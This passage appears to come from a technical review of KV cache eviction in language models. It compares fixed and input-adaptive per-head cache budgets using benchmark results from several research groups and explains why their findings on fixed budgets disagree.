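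Step 2 follows the learned ranking, so a head also gets more places if its ranking puts strongly attended entries far down the list. The larger budget can partly compensate for a poor token score.

Gu and colleagues tested the budgets with Qwen3-0.6B on RULER at 8,192 tokens, keeping a quarter of the cache. Every compressed version used the same token scores.

| Budgets | RULER average | Needle tasks |
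|---|---|---|
| Equal | 58.86 | 72.78 |
| Equal-mass budgets, shuffled among the heads | 57.14 | 68.92 |
| Fixed table | 62.33 | 75.25 |
| Equal-mass budgets, each for its own head | 67.60 | 86.17 |
| Full cache | 70.01 | 86.95 |

Two training runs of the reference version differed by 0.28 points, so the differences are probably not noise. Shuffled budgets did worse than an equal split, so unequal budgets help only if the right heads get the large ones. The fixed table, which contains each head's average equal-mass budget over a set of calibration texts, achieved 40% of the gain. Some of what the rule measures is therefore stable across inputs, but most of the benefit came from adapting to the current one.

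In their main RULER tests, Gu and colleagues compress the document before the model receives the question, and the controls appear to follow the same procedure. If so, favouring diffuse heads raised needle scores by 13 points in the setting where it should be risky. The learned token scores may explain why, because Gu and colleagues train them to identify entries that the rest of the cache cannot replace, so even a head with a small budget may keep the isolated facts. The full method also guarantees each head a quarter of an equal share, which is 512 entries when the average per head is 2,048.

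### Why the papers disagree about fixed budgets

In control experiments by Gu and colleagues, budgets set from the input scored 5.27 points higher than a fixed table. Maiorca and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen3-8B, where their fixed Head Mass table beat Ada-KV by 19 points at eightfold compression. The two comparisons used different models, token scores and queries for setting the budgets.

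Differences between models can change the outcome of a close comparison, as ChampionKV's results show. They are less likely to explain gaps this large, especially as both comparisons used Qwen3 models. But one model is more than ten times the size of the other, and Gu and colleagues did not repeat their controls on a larger model.

Token scores account for much more. Maiorca and colleagues gave Ada-KV a better token score, which removed most of its deficit at fourfold compression, the level Gu and colleagues tested, but little of it at sixteenfold.

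The choice of queries used to score entries affects accuracy even when all heads have equal budgets. In *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) have the model write short trial continuations before eviction and score the prompt's entries with the queries from these continuations. With 128 entries per head in Mistral-7B, using one continuation instead of the prompt's own queries raised the LongBench average from 35.87 to 39.81. Several continuations raised it to 40.28. For comparison, in tests by Feng and colleagues, Ada-KV's budgets raised the same model's score from 34.55 to 35.48 at that cache size. However, the method of Bilal and colleagues took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long per example as an earlier eviction method.

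These results suggest the two findings on fixed budgets are compatible. Gu and colleagues built their fixed table from the same kind of measurement as their adaptive budgets, so their comparison isolates the benefit of following the current input. Head Mass and Ada-KV, however, use different queries, and Head Mass can move places between layers. A fixed table based on informative queries can therefore beat adaptive budgets based on uninformative ones, even if adapting to the input helps when the queries are equally good. Settling the question would require comparing fixed and adaptive budgets that use the same answer-like queries and the same token scores.

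Gu and colleagues switch to a fixed table of budgets for mathematics problems. The prompts are short and the cache fills up while the model writes, so attention at the end of the prompt is a poor guide to how much cache each head will need. They average the equal-mass budgets from 16 ordinary documents of about 8,000 tokens and apply them to every problem. With an average of 1,024 entries per KV head, Qwen3-8B solved 45.0% of a set of competition problems, compared with 70.0% with the full cache and 22.1% with random eviction, which was the best of the other methods. They did not test equal budgets on these problems, so it is unclear how much the table contributed.
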